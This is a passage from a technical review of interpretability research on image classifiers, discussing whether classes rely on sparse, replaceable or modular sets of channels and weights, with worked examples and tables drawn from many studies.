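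On new images, the sub-networks averaged 47.5% accuracy, compared with 52.3% for the intact network. Their average sparsity was 45.3%, with a standard deviation of 16.2 points between classes. Hamblin and colleagues use "sparsity" for the share of connections kept, though it usually means the share removed, which would leave 54.7%. On either reading, preserving about nine tenths of the accuracy on a class took roughly half of the connections. That is much less sparse than 20 channels per class in a last layer, although one figure counts connections across a whole network and the other counts channels in one layer.

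The substitution test is demanding because each sub-network's score has to compete with the intact network's scores for the other 999 classes. It is also lenient in one way, because the intact network still gives "dog" a high score when the photograph shows a dog. This helps to reject "cat" even if the cat sub-network has lost the connections that would have lowered its score. The result therefore doesn't show that a network made up only of such sub-networks would work as well.

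Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle (2025) report a much smaller number for the same network in their poster *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks*. A median of 5.0% of connections was enough to achieve 85% of the intact network's substitution accuracy. Accuracy often rose as they removed connections, peaking at a median of 188% of the original value with 13.3% of connections remaining. They suggest that inhibition in the full network resolves conflicts between competing pathways, and that removing connections frees a class from this interference.

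False alarms could also explain the increase. For a class with the average accuracy of 52.3%, reaching 188% of that accuracy would mean recognising about 98% of its images. A sub-network that scores every photograph too highly for the class would also recognise nearly all of the class's images. The poster's abstract mentions no correction for false alarms and no adjustable bias, and classes needed far more connections in the study that used both. The two studies also had different accuracy targets, so the correction may not account for the whole difference. Until someone applies both measures to the same sub-networks, 5% is better read as the share of connections that keeps a class score high than as the share that keeps recognition accurate.

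### Running only the channels that the chosen classes need

A phone app that only has to tell cats from dogs doesn't need a network for 1,000 classes. Hu and colleagues used this idea to save computation. They placed an adjustable gate behind every channel of a trained network, froze all the weights and adjusted the gates separately for each image by minimising

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x),\, f(x;\lambda)\big) + \gamma\,\lVert\lambda\rVert_1.$$

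The first term measures how far the gated network's probabilities are from the original ones, and the second pushes the gates towards zero. A channel's average gate value over 100 images of a class indicates how important the channel is for that class. For a task with two or three classes, the researchers ran only the channels whose average value exceeded a threshold for at least one of those classes. They restricted both the test images and the possible answers to the same classes. The table gives their results for CIFAR-10.

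| Network and task | Full network | Reduced network | Channels kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, plane or truck | 99.0% | 98.9% | 33% |
| VGG16, cat or dog | 92.9% | 92.2% | 40% |
| VGG16, plane, bird or cat | 96.7% | 95.9% | 50% |
| ResNet18, plane or truck | 99.4% | 98.1% | 53% |
| ResNet18, cat or dog | 93.7% | 92.3% | 73% |

Even though these tasks are easy, the reduced networks kept a third or more of their channels. Similar classes needed more channels than dissimilar ones, and three classes needed more than two. The reduced VGG16 kept more channels in early layers than in later ones, as one would expect if every class relies on edges and textures. The reduction is larger when measured in parameters (weights and biases). The VGG16 for planes and trucks kept 33% of its channels but only 11% of its parameters, because most weights connect one channel to another, so keeping about a third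 of the channels at both ends leaves about a ninth of the weights.

The number of classes in the original training set also seems to matter. For pairs of classes from CIFAR-100, VGG16 kept 48.6% of its channels on average and ResNet18 kept 63.1%, with losses of 1.0 and 1.4 points. As with CHIP, the sparsity depends on a penalty, but here it also depends on a threshold, which Hu and colleagues set separately for each network and dataset. A more careful search might therefore find smaller sets of channels.

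On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues chose to keep more than 90% of VGG16's channels, and accuracy on pairs of classes rose by 14.3 points on average. They attribute the gain to removing channels that carried misleading context from other classes. It seems at least as likely that much of the gain came from restricting the answers to the two classes. They report 60% to 80% accuracy for the full network on these tasks, which is about what VGG16 achieves when it chooses among all 1,000 classes. With only two answers allowed, we would expect it to be far more accurate, as it was on CIFAR-100.

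In *CAP’NN*, Hemmat, San Miguel and Davoodi let the network answer with any class. They removed units from the last six layers of a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, based on how often each unit fired for the classes a particular user expected to see, and did not retrain the network. They stopped before accuracy on any of those classes fell by more than 3%. They report top-5 accuracies below 100% for two-class tasks, which would be impossible if the network could choose only between those two classes.

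The network kept 29% of its parameters on average with 5 classes, 48% with 10 and 90% with 100. These percentages aren't the shares of channels it kept, because almost nine tenths of VGG-16's parameters are in its fully connected layers. But we would expect this kind of growth even if each class needed only a few channels. If every class needed 40 of a layer's 256 channels, and the sets were independent, 5 classes would together need about 57% of the channels, 10 classes 82% and 20 classes 97%.

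Accuracy on the chosen classes often rose after the removals, by up to 10% for two classes and 5.6% for five. Hemmat and colleagues attribute this to "miseffectual" units, which support the wrong class. To find these units, they listed the five classes that the network most often confused with the correct one, then looked for units in the last hidden layer that contributed more to those classes. In the five-channel example, channel 3 is miseffectual for cats. Removing it raises the margin for the cat picture from 1.5 to 2.1, but also makes the network classify the average dog as a cat. All the test photographs in *CAP’NN* came from the user's chosen classes, so the reported accuracy doesn't include mistakes of this kind on other classes. That is reasonable for a user who will never photograph a dog, but the remaining units are not enough to recognise a cat among everything else that a user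 might photograph.

### Class circuits in vision transformers

Most recent image classifiers are transformers, which divide an image into patches and pass information between them. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) looked for the connections that such a network needs to recognise one class. These connections, or edges, link the network's attention heads and small fully connected blocks. In ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, fewer than 10% of the edges were enough for nearly perfect accuracy on a class. The best gradient-based method needed about ten times as many edges for similar accuracy.

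This 10% is not comparable with 10% of the channels in a convolutional layer. Each edge in ViT-B carries 768 numbers for every patch of the image, so a circuit with few edges can still transmit a lot of information. The researchers also replaced the object in each photograph with plausible background and gave the removed edges the activations from this altered image instead of zeros. The circuit therefore has to carry only what the object adds to the scene, while the rest of the network still processes the background.

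They measured accuracy on images of the target class, which again leaves open whether a circuit would also assign other images to that class. A further experiment on OpenCLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, partly answers this. They merged the circuits for two classes, and the merged circuit could distinguish the two without further training, whereas a circuit that always gave the same answer would have been right only half the time.

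When Melander and colleagues applied CODEC to ViT-B, contributions were again sparser than activations, but removing the top channels for a class was less selective than in ResNet-50. In the deeper half of the network, removing the channels most active for a class from the main stream of information between blocks hurt recognition of other classes more than recognition of that class. The most active channels there seem to make the network less likely to choose the class they respond to, as if a channel that fired most strongly for cats were evidence against "cat".

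The circuits of Żukowska and colleagues also varied between runs. They repeated the search 20 times for each class, using a different sample of 128 images each time. Two circuits for the same class had an overlap of 0.6 to 0.8, measured as the number of edges they shared divided by the number found in either. At that overlap, two circuits of 100 edges each would share between 75 and 89. About a third of the edges appeared in at least 90% of runs, and larger samples of images gave more consistent circuits. Żukowska and colleagues attribute the remaining variation to redundancy in the model, where several overlapping sets of connections can each support recognition of the same class.

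## Why an important channel can be replaceable

A network may still recognise a class after losing a channel because the channel contributed little or because another channel was doing the same job. Suppose two nearly identical channels each add 0.8 to the margin for "cat" on a photograph, and all the other channels together add −0.6.

| Channels removed | Margin | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | Cat |
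| Either of the two | 0.2 | Cat |
| Both | −0.6 | Another class |

If either of two channels can make up for the loss of the other, a researcher who removes one channel at a time and counts correct answers would conclude that neither matters, even though the network needs at least one of them.

A channel is replaceable if the other channels in its layer can supply its function. The network may survive a channel's removal even if that channel is not replaceable. If one of the two channels responded to whiskers and the other to ears, this photograph would give the same three margins, but neither channel could replace the other in a picture that shows only ears. To tell these cases apart, we must try to rebuild the missing channel's output from the remaining channels. If the two channels are near-duplicates, copying the remaining one's output restores the margin to about 1.0 on every photograph,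 but if they respond to whiskers and ears, this works only where their outputs happen to match.

*Frivolous Units* (2019) makes a related distinction between prunable units, which a network can lose without harm, and redundant units, whose activity other units duplicate. A unit with outgoing weights of zero is prunable even if no other unit in the layer has similar activity. Both kinds tended to become more common as networks got wider.

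### Measuring relevance and replaceability separately

In *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability*, published in May 2026, Safaai, Landau and colleagues gave every channel two sets of scores. They trained ResNet-18, VGG-16 and MobileNetV2 (a compact network designed for phones) on CIFAR-100, five times each from different random starting points. They then froze the networks and measured all the channels on the same 5,000 training images.

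The "local axis" describes how hard a channel is to replace, using two quantities. Input capture measures how much the channel's output varies as its input changes. If $w_i$ is the filter's list of weights and $\Sigma_X$ is the covariance matrix of the input patches, the variance of the output is $s_i = w_i^\top \Sigma_X w_i$, and

$$I_X(i) = \tfrac12 \log\left(1 + \frac{s_i}{\sigma_0^2}\right).$$

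Here $\sigma_0^2$ is the median variance in the layer, so a typical channel scores 0.35 and a channel with ten times the median variance scores 1.20. The other quantity, peer overlap, averages a measure of shared information over the other channels in a layer of $N$:

$$\bar R_X(i) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i} -\tfrac12 \log\left(1-\rho_{ij}^2\right),$$

where $\rho_{ij}$ is the correlation between channels $i$ and $j$. A correlation of 0.5 adds 0.14 to the sum and a correlation of 0.99 adds 1.96. A channel with high input capture and low overlap carries a strong signal that its neighbours lack.

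The average can miss a duplicate like the one in the cat example. In a layer of 512 channels, a channel that has a correlation of 0.99 with one other channel and no correlation with the rest has an overlap of 0.0038. A channel that has a correlation of only 0.1 with every other channel has a higher overlap, 0.0050, although the first channel is much easier to replace.

The "target axis" describes relevance to the task. Its main quantity is

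$$I(T;Y_i) = -\tfrac12\log\left(1-\rho_{T,i}^2\right),$$

where $T$ is the margin and $\rho_{T,i}$ is the correlation between that margin and the channel's mean activation. A further quantity measures how much a pair of channels reveals about the margin beyond what the better of the two reveals alone.

After training, input capture and task information were almost unrelated, with an average rank correlation of 0.012 within a layer. Before training, the correlation was 0.71 in ResNet-18 and 0.72 in VGG-16. It fell to 0.39 and 0.05 after ten epochs, and ended at 0.22 and 0.02 in the networks that the researchers tracked throughout training. The two measures therefore remained somewhat correlated in those ResNet-18s, as they did in ConvNeXt-T, a more modern convolutional network, where the correlation was 0.15.

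Safaai and colleagues explain the separation with a simplified linear model. A filter gains input capture fastest by moving towards $\Sigma_X w_i$, which emphasises the patterns that vary most in its input. It gains task information by moving along

$$c - \frac{b_i}{\sigma_0^2+s_i}\,\Sigma_X w_i,$$

where $c$ is the covariance between the input and the margin, and $b_i = w_i^\top c$. The subtraction removes part of the high-variance direction, so the two directions can be nearly at right angles. In ResNet-18 they stayed close to that throughout training. The actual training steps soon pointed along neither, so the model shows how the axes can separate without showing that training aims for either of them.

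The near-zero correlation may come partly from how task information was measured. The formula captures only linear relationships. When the researchers estimated task information with a method that doesn't have this limit, the two rankings of channels barely agreed, with average correlations between 0.02 and 0.10 in the three networks. A ranking that depends so much on the method could easily show little relation to anything else. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the same formula gave a correlation of about 0.7 before training.

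### Rebuilding a channel from its neighbours

To test replaceability, Safaai and colleagues removed 2,720 channels one at a time, without retraining, and recorded how much the network's loss (its error) increased. They then predicted each channel's output from eight other channels in its layer, using a linear formula fitted on separate images, and fed the prediction to the next layer. Where removal had raised the loss by more than 0.001, using the prediction reduced that increase in 84% of cases and typically reversed 69% of it.

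Some of this recovery may not require information from the neighbours, because a constant at the channel's usual level can also repair damage from zeroing. Setting the channel to its average instead would show how much the neighbours add.

Reconstruction quality had a correlation of 0.42 with the share of the damage that the reconstruction undid, compared with 0.23 for task information. Among channels with similar task information, the correlation was 0.22 for reconstruction quality and 0.01 for input capture. These results are unsurprising, since a better copy should restore more. A more useful finding is that overlap also predicted the damage itself, though weakly. In pairs of channels with the same input capture, the one with more overlap caused less damage 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Input capture and overlap together accounted for less than 4% of the variation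 in damage within layers.

Predicting a channel generally took more neighbours in deeper layers. For each channel, the researchers looked for the smallest group of neighbours that could predict it at least 95% as well as all its neighbours together. Near the input, a single neighbour was enough for 28% to 48% of channels. In the deepest layers, 67% to 78% of channels needed at least ten, the largest group size the search allowed. Because the 95% threshold is relative, one neighbour can meet it even for a channel that all the neighbours together predict badly. The trend still matters for lists of channels per class, which mostly come from late layers. Removing pairs of channels may expose duplicates in an early layer but miss replaceable channels in a late one, where a channel's function may be spread over too many others for pair removal to detect.

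### Which ranking is better for pruning?

The researchers also removed between 10% and 95% of each network's channels, briefly retrained the networks, and compared rankings at equal savings in computation. They summarised each ranking by the area under its accuracy curve. The best ranking based on the local axis beat the best ranking based on the target axis by 8.0 points in ResNet-18, 6.6 in VGG-16 and 10.1 in MobileNetV2. It also scored higher in all 11 additional combinations of network and dataset.

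The results look less favourable to either axis when simpler methods are included. The following areas come from a wider comparison, which covers a slightly narrower range of savings:

| Basis of the ranking | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local axis, best method | 0.669 | 0.483 | 0.420 |
| Target axis, best method | 0.606 | 0.448 | 0.346 |
| Filter norm | 0.393 | 0.563 | 0.313 |
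| Random | 0.614 | 0.523 | 0.285 |

In VGG-16, both the filter norm and random removal did better than the best local ranking. Random removal also matched or beat the best target ranking in two of the three networks. One likely reason is that random removal takes a similar share of channels from every layer, whereas a ranking across the whole network can leave some layers almost empty. Safaai and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on how removals are divided among layers and on the amount of retraining. Some of their local methods also include rules for that division, so their advantage doesn't come from measuring replaceability alone. The evidence supports the claim that replaceability is a better guide to pruning than task relevance, but not that it is the best guide.

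### From all classes to one

The main target in these experiments is the margin on images of all 100 classes, so a channel that matters only for tigers can look irrelevant. As a control, the researchers replaced the margin with a label that marks one class against the rest. The correlation with input capture was still only 0.095, though this was the highest of the six targets they tried. The one-class ranking barely agreed with the margin ranking, scoring 0.05 on a scale where 1 means identical order.

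The control therefore suggests that a channel's relevance to a single class is a poor predictor of how much of its input it captures. It doesn't show whether the channel is replaceable for that class, because the researchers did not repeat the removal, rebuilding or pruning tests class by class. They also measured overlap on images of all classes, and two channels could be nearly identical over the whole dataset but still differ on the few images that separate tigers from leopards. To test replaceability for tigers, researchers would need to rebuild the channel on photographs of tigers and similar animals, then count how many the network classifies correctly.

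### What a short list leaves out

A list of channels whose individual removal destroys recognition contains only channels without a substitute. If extra channels never did any harm, the list would contain exactly the channels shared by all sufficient sets. In the cat example, the network needs one of the two duplicates, but either will do. Each of the two smallest sufficient sets contains a different duplicate, and neither duplicate is on the list. A network can therefore depend heavily on a small group of channels even if the list of individually necessary channels is short.

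A different problem with lists of sufficient channels is that many may be equally good. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. Two nodes, A and B, each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A circuit (a selected part of the network) that contains only A reproduces the output perfectly, and so does one that contains only B. Both circuits are the same size, so looking for the smallest one doesn't decide between them. Forcing single nodes to chosen values resolves the tie. If the input is 0 and a researcher sets B to 1, the output becomes 1, which a circuit without B cannot predict. Only the circuit with both nodes predicts the result of every such test. In an image classifier, one could similarly increase the activation of a suspected duplicate channel on photographs of dogs and see whether the cat score rises.

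Removing elements from a set one at a time doesn't reliably find the smallest set that works. In an example from *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), sets of three, two and one elements all compute the same function. Removing any single element from the set of three breaks it, but removing two particular elements together doesn't, because the remaining element is sufficient alone.

This also happens in trained networks. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tested every candidate circuit in small networks and found that several usually explained the same behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found circuits with different structures but the same function in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models and found that alternative sufficient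 groups were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high.

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) provide some of the clearest evidence for image classifiers in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*. They trained a probe to classify CIFAR-10 using a random 20% of the 2,048 channels at the end of an ImageNet ResNet-50. Its accuracy was within 5% of that of a probe trained on all the channels, and different random choices gave similar results. We could therefore divide the layer into five sets with no channels in common and expect each to do about as well. The effect depends on width, since a ResNet-50 with only eight channels in this layer needed more than 90% of them. The losses from using fewer channels also fell mainly on a few classes, so a set that is sufficient on average may still be a poor choice for one of those classes.

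The choice of example images can also determine which sufficient set a method finds. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Certified Circuits* by searching for a class's channels 1,000 times, leaving out each example image with 60% probability in each search. They kept only the channels selected in more than 95% of the searches. With 99.9% confidence, adding, removing or swapping any one example image does not change these decisions. Using only the stable channels, 34% of the total, a ResNet-101 recognised 95% of a class's images on average, compared with 83% using the 70% of channels selected by an ordinary search.

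These accuracies again come only from images of the target class, so they don't measure false alarms. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, the intact network recognised 7% of images and the stable circuits recognised 94%. Such a large improvement is easier to explain if the reduced networks favour their target class whatever the image shows.

A stable set isn't necessarily the only one that works, since a method can select the same set every time and miss an equally good alternative. Requiring stability can even exclude both of two near-duplicate channels from the final circuit. If each takes the last place on the list in about half the searches, neither reaches the 95% cutoff.

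### Searching for duplicates

Removing channels in groups is the most direct way to find duplicates, but a layer of 512 channels has 130,816 pairs and about 22 million groups of three. Testing every group is practical only in very small systems. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) used one such system, a game-playing network, to compare removing single elements with removing several at once.

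*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* found that one pair of units in a small digit classifier was essential for recognizing many sixes. With another pair, the network misread certain ones and threes only when both units were removed, and those digits lay close together on a map of visual similarity. Either unit could apparently compensate for the loss of the other on particular ways of writing the digits. Two channels can thus be interchangeable for part of a class but not for the rest.

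Zhou and colleagues' greedy search for groups of channels avoids testing every combination, but it can miss duplicates at first. In the cat example, removing either duplicate does not lower accuracy, so the search does not prioritize them. Measuring the margin would help, because removing either one lowers it by 0.8. It would not help if a later layer used only the larger of the two activations, because the margin would then hardly change until both were removed.

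Shapley values handle both cases in principle, because they average over sets that include ones where one duplicate is already missing. If the other channels stay on and a correct prediction counts as 1, each duplicate gets 0.5. This advantage is weaker in Ghorbani and Zou's estimate for Inception-v3, because it covers little beyond the removal of the first tenth of the filters. Within that tenth, a duplicate gets credit only if the other has already been removed. The chance that both are in that tenth and the other is removed first is $0.1^2/2 = 0.005$. A filter without a substitute has a 0.1 chance of getting credit, so a duplicate would get about a twentieth as much.

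Even so, removing filters in order of Shapley value hurt recognition of the four example classes more than removing them in order of the damage each caused when removed alone. We would expect this if filters can substitute for one another, although noise in the single-removal results could also contribute. Ghorbani and Zou also trained a face classifier with dropout, which switches off random filters during training and so encourages redundancy. Shapley values moved closer to zero, and the network could lose almost half of its filters, starting with the least valuable, without much harm. Removing the 30 most valuable filters still ruined its performance.

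Another approach is to find a sufficient set, exclude its channels and repeat until no sufficient set remains. In the cat example, the first search would find one duplicate, the second would find the other, and the third would fail. The closest published test is by Wong and colleagues, who did a single round for all classes together. The original last layer of their ten-class network had at least two separate sets of weights that were nearly sufficient.

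The second set failed with the refitted sparse layer because the layer made little use of the other channels, even though they had not lost information. The form of the penalty affects which channels such a layer uses. An L1 penalty is the same whether two exact copies share a weight or one carries all of it, and with near-copies a tiny advantage can decide which one stays. The squared term in the elastic net favours sharing the weight. To repeat the search properly, a researcher would have to refit the last layer after each exclusion and test each new set on the chosen class and the classes most easily confused with it.

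## Whether the channels for a class form a module

Suppose a researcher has found every channel that matters for recognising cats, including the duplicates. Those channels could be a self-contained cat detector, which an engineer could remove or copy into another network. They could also be a small subset of a network in which every class depends on channels that many other classes also use. Only the self-contained detector would be a module, and it would have to pass four tests.

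| Test | What a module for cats must show |
|---|---|
| Overlap | Few of its channels also matter for other classes |
| Wiring | Its channels connect mainly to one another |
| Damage | Removing it stops the network from recognising cats but leaves other classes intact |
| Working alone | Without the rest of the network, it still accepts cats and rejects everything else |

A set of channels can pass one test for a module and fail another. In the five-channel network from the earlier sections, channels 1 and 4 contribute most to the cat score for the cat picture, and channels 1 and 3 contribute most to the dog score for an average dog. If we remove channels 1 and 4, the network classifies the cat as a dog but still classifies the dog correctly, so the removal harms only cat classification. However, the two sets share channel 1. Channels 1 and 4 also can't distinguish cats from dogs on their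 own, because they classify the average dog as a cat.

The wiring test doesn't apply to these five channels because channels in the same layer have no connections to one another. Most published lists of channels per class cover a single layer. Such a list could at most be one layer's part of a module that spans several layers.

### From few channels to modules

It is tempting to infer modules from sparsity as follows:

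1. Only a few channels matter for each class.
2. Different classes depend on different sets of channels.
3. Each set works independently of the others.
4. The network is therefore a collection of modules, one for each class.

Whether only a few channels matter for a class depends on how their importance is measured. Bau and colleagues reduced a VGG-16's accuracy on a chosen scene to close to chance by removing 20 of 512 channels, but Andrade and Konkle had to keep roughly half of AlexNet's connections to preserve most of its accuracy on a class.

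The sets differ between classes, but that is a weak condition for modularity. There are about 3 × 10²⁰ ways to choose ten channels from 512, so each of 1,000 classes could easily have a different set even if every channel in it also served other classes.

Most of the argument therefore depends on independence, which removal experiments test in only one direction. If the network still recognises dogs after the cat channels are removed, dog recognition doesn't depend on those channels. This doesn't show that the cat channels can recognise cats without the dog channels. In the five-channel network they can't, because rejecting dogs requires channel 3, which supports "dog". Even sets of channels that work independently may not be modules in the structural sense, since none of the premises concerns how channels are connected.

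### A thousand classes and 512 channels

If ten channels matter for each of VGG16's 1,000 classes, the average channel in its last convolutional layer matters for about 20 classes. At most 51 classes could each have ten channels that no other class uses. Even with one channel per class, 1,000 classes would need almost twice as many channels as the layer has, so if every class needs channels in this layer, some classes have to share them.

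Comparing only a few classes can miss this sharing, because two random lists of ten channels usually have none in common. But if the lists were random, each class would still share at least one channel with about 180 others.

This counting argument concerns averages, so a few classes could still have their own channels. If 25 classes had ten exclusive channels each, the other 975 classes would share the remaining 262 channels, each of which would serve about 37 classes. The argument also does not apply to CIFAR-10, the dataset used in several of the most direct tests of modularity, because ten channels for each of its ten classes would take up only 100 of 512.

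Connections also far outnumber channels. The last convolutional layer of VGG16 has 512 × 512 = 262,144 connections from one channel to another, or about 262 per class. Classes could therefore have their own connections while sharing every channel.

### Related classes share more

Many channels respond to textures and parts of objects, and similar objects share many of these. A channel for fur can raise the scores of a hundred dog breeds, and the network then needs other channels to tell the breeds apart. This would explain why Agrawal and colleagues found more overlap between related classes in AlexNet, and why two kinds of frog shared important channels in Cui and colleagues' tests of VGG16.

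Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for this kind of sharing across ImageNet's hierarchy of classes, in which a Pembroke corgi is a corgi and a corgi is a dog. They studied DINOv2, a vision transformer that learned from images without class labels. For each layer, they trained a sparse autoencoder that describes the activations with 12,288 features, few of them active at once. They listed the classes that activate each feature and found the smallest group in the hierarchy that contains them all. The feature's coverage is

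$$\text{coverage}_k = \frac{|C_k|}{|L(h_k)|},$$

where $C_k$ is the set of classes that activate feature $k$, and $L(h_k)$ is the set of all classes in that smallest group.

In layer 24, most features responded either to a single class or to many unrelated ones. One exception responded to seven of ImageNet's roughly 59 kinds of bird, a coverage of only 0.119. By layer 36, 90 features covered a whole group of two or more classes. The groups included warships, woodwind instruments, whales, and sharks and rays. DINOv2 was trained without labels, so the sharing must come from the images themselves. Still, 90 features are less than 1% of the total, and small groups, such as ImageNet's two kinds of whale, are easy to cover completely.

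If classes share channels mainly within groups, the network could have modules for groups instead of classes. Suppose the 1,000 classes fall into 30 groups, such as dogs, birds and vehicles. Each group could then have 17 of the 512 channels in VGG16's last convolutional layer to itself. The counting argument therefore rules out a separate module for every class in that layer, but not a separate module for every group.

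### Do the connections form clusters?

To test the wiring, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, turned trained networks into graphs. Each channel is a point. A line joins two channels in adjacent layers, and its weight is the sum of the absolute values of the kernel between them. An algorithm called spectral clustering then divides the points into 12 clusters, with as much of the weight as possible inside them. The researchers scored the division by its normalised cut:

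$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{12} \frac{W(X_i, \bar X_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)}.$$

Here $W(X_i, \bar X_i)$ is the total weight of the lines that leave cluster $i$, and $\text{vol}(X_i)$ is the sum, over the cluster's channels, of the weights of all lines at each channel. The n-cut divided by 12 is the average share of a cluster's connection weight that leads out of the cluster.

A few large weights can produce clusters by chance, so as a control, Filan and colleagues shuffled the line weights within each layer and clustered the shuffled networks in the same way. The table gives the share of weight that leaves the clusters in six networks trained on ImageNet.

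| Network | Trained network | Average of 100 shuffled versions |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 65.0% | 68.4% |
| VGG-19 | 61.1% | 63.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 65.8% | 70.9% |
| ResNet-34 | 52.7% | 53.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 34.4% | 34.9% |
| Inception-V3 | 24.2% | 24.5% |

Each network was more clusterable than at least 99 of its 100 shuffled versions, so the arrangement of the weights isn't random. But the differences are only 0.3 to 5.1 points. A module should have weak connections to the rest of the network, whereas in VGG-16 almost two thirds of the weight still leads out of the clusters.

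The lower shares in ResNet-50 and Inception-V3 don't show that these networks have class modules. Filan and colleagues think Inception-V3's share is probably low because the network is designed with parallel branches. Depth may also lower the shares, because a cluster in a network with dozens of layers can be a block of consecutive layers. Such a block contains many of its own connections without separating any classes.

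Results for smaller convolutional networks were mixed. The researchers trained 25 VGG networks on CIFAR-10 under five training regimes, and only one network was more clusterable than all 50 of its shuffled versions. After they pruned 90% of the weights, nine of the ten networks trained with dropout passed this test, but none of the other 15 did. In an earlier paper, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, Filan, Hod and colleagues (2020) also found that dropout increased clusterability in small, fully connected networks. They described the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

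In one of the 2021 experiments, Filan and colleagues trained fully connected networks on a mixture of two datasets, with handwritten digits for five of the classes and pictures of vertical lines for the other five. If the networks had handled the two kinds of image in separate modules, they should have been more clusterable than networks trained on either dataset alone. Instead, their clusterability fell between the two, with 69% of the weight leaving the clusters, compared with 74% for digits alone and 61% for lines alone.

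The graph also treats positive and negative weights alike. A channel that strongly suppresses another counts as closely connected to it, so a cluster could consist of channels that support rival classes.

### What the clusters do

Filan (2024) argues in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* that a cluster in the graph helps us understand a network only if it has a function. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested whether clusters have functions by switching them off. They divided ImageNet networks into 32 clusters and smaller networks into 16, using either the weights or the correlations between activations. They then split each cluster by layer and compared each piece with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

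They measured the drop in overall accuracy and the gap between the classes that lost the most and the least accuracy. Removing a class module should produce a large gap, because accuracy would fall sharply for one class or a few related ones and stay the same for the rest.

In VGG-16, removing a cluster of channels based on the weights typically reduced overall accuracy about one and a half times as much as removing a random group. The gap between classes was only about two thirds as large, so the damage was spread more evenly across classes. In ResNet-18, a typical cluster did slightly less damage than a random group, although an unusually large number of clusters were among the most damaging.

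The CIFAR-10 results are also evidence against class modules. The typical gap was between a quarter and a half of the gap for random groups. One of the four clustering methods produced more highly class-specific clusters than chance would, but these clusters weren't typical.

Hod and colleagues also generated images that excite all the channels in a cluster. In VGG-16, these images excited clusters more strongly than images generated for random groups of channels excited those groups. The channels in a cluster therefore seem to respond to related visual patterns, but not to the same class. This makes sense if a network groups its channels by what they detect. For example, a cluster of fur detectors would be coherent and important, and removing it would hurt dozens of classes.

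With 32 clusters, the method couldn't have found a separate module for each of the 1,000 classes. But it could have found modules for groups of about 30 classes, and those should have produced large gaps.

### Weights that only one class needs

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) started from functions instead of clusters. They froze a trained network and learned a mask that keeps or removes each weight. They trained the mask on one task, with a penalty for every weight kept, so that it kept the weights needed for that task. To check whether other tasks also depend on those weights, they inverted the mask, which removes exactly the weights it had kept.

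They tried this first on networks that do arithmetic on two-digit numbers, keeping the last two digits of each result. Some networks computed two sums, $a+b$ and $c+d$, with separate inputs and outputs for each. Others either added or multiplied the same two numbers, depending on an extra input. These are the results for feedforward networks, where guessing would be right about 1% of the time:

| Tasks | Weights removed | Accuracy on the task that needs them | Accuracy on the other task |
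|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate sums | Those for $a+b$ | 20% | 94% |
| Two separate sums | Those for $c+d$ | 21% | 92% |
| Adding or multiplying | Those for addition | 13% | 69% |
| Adding or multiplying | Those for multiplication | 17% | 20% |

The two sums come close to being modules. Their weights overlap little, removing one set mostly leaves the other sum intact, and each set alone computes its sum with 100% accuracy. The network learned the same operation twice, even though it could have reused one set of weights. The weights for addition and multiplication overlap much more, although the operations are different. Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends mainly on whether tasks have the same inputs and outputs, and less on how similar the tasks are. All the classes of an image classifier start from the same pixels, so we should expect them to share at least their early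 weights.

The researchers then tested classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. They trained one mask on all ten classes and ten more masks that each left out one class. They kept the last layer's connections to the omitted class, so any drop in accuracy had to come from earlier layers. Leaving out a class lowered accuracy on that class by 40% to 60% in a small convolutional network and by almost 100% in a ResNet with 110 layers, with little effect on the other classes. By the damage test, the networks had weights specific to each class.

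The mistakes made after removing a class's weights also show which classes rely on similar features. Without the weights for aeroplanes, the small network classified many aeroplanes as birds or ships, which often appear against a similar blue background. Removing the weights for cats improved its recognition of dogs, and vice versa. When a class's weights were removed, networks trained with dropout lost more accuracy on that class than networks trained without dropout, so they depended more on class-specific weights.

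These results are the best evidence for class modules in ordinary classifiers, but the procedure probably overstates how exclusive the weights are. While a mask trains on the other nine classes, "cat" is never the right answer, so removing weights that raise the cat score tends to improve performance. In the five-channel network, a mask trained only on dogs would remove channel 1, which supplies 3.42 of the average dog's 5.17 points but adds 3.80 to the cat score. A mask may therefore remove weights that the intact network uses for other classes.

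The experiments also concern weights, not channels. Csordás and colleagues compare units to wires that can carry signals for several functions, each with its own weights. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) gives a small example, a network that passes five inputs through only two hidden units and reconstructs them at the output. All five inputs share the two units, but each weight serves only one input. The paper's method recovered five separate sub-networks, and changing the weights along one of them mainly affected its own output.

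Chrisman and colleagues doubt that large networks keep even the weights for different functions separate, because this would limit how many functions fit into a network. They expect the functions to use overlapping sets of weights, and call this circuit superposition. If they are right, a researcher may be able to change one function almost separately from the others, even though no part of the network is used only for that function.

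### A branch for animals

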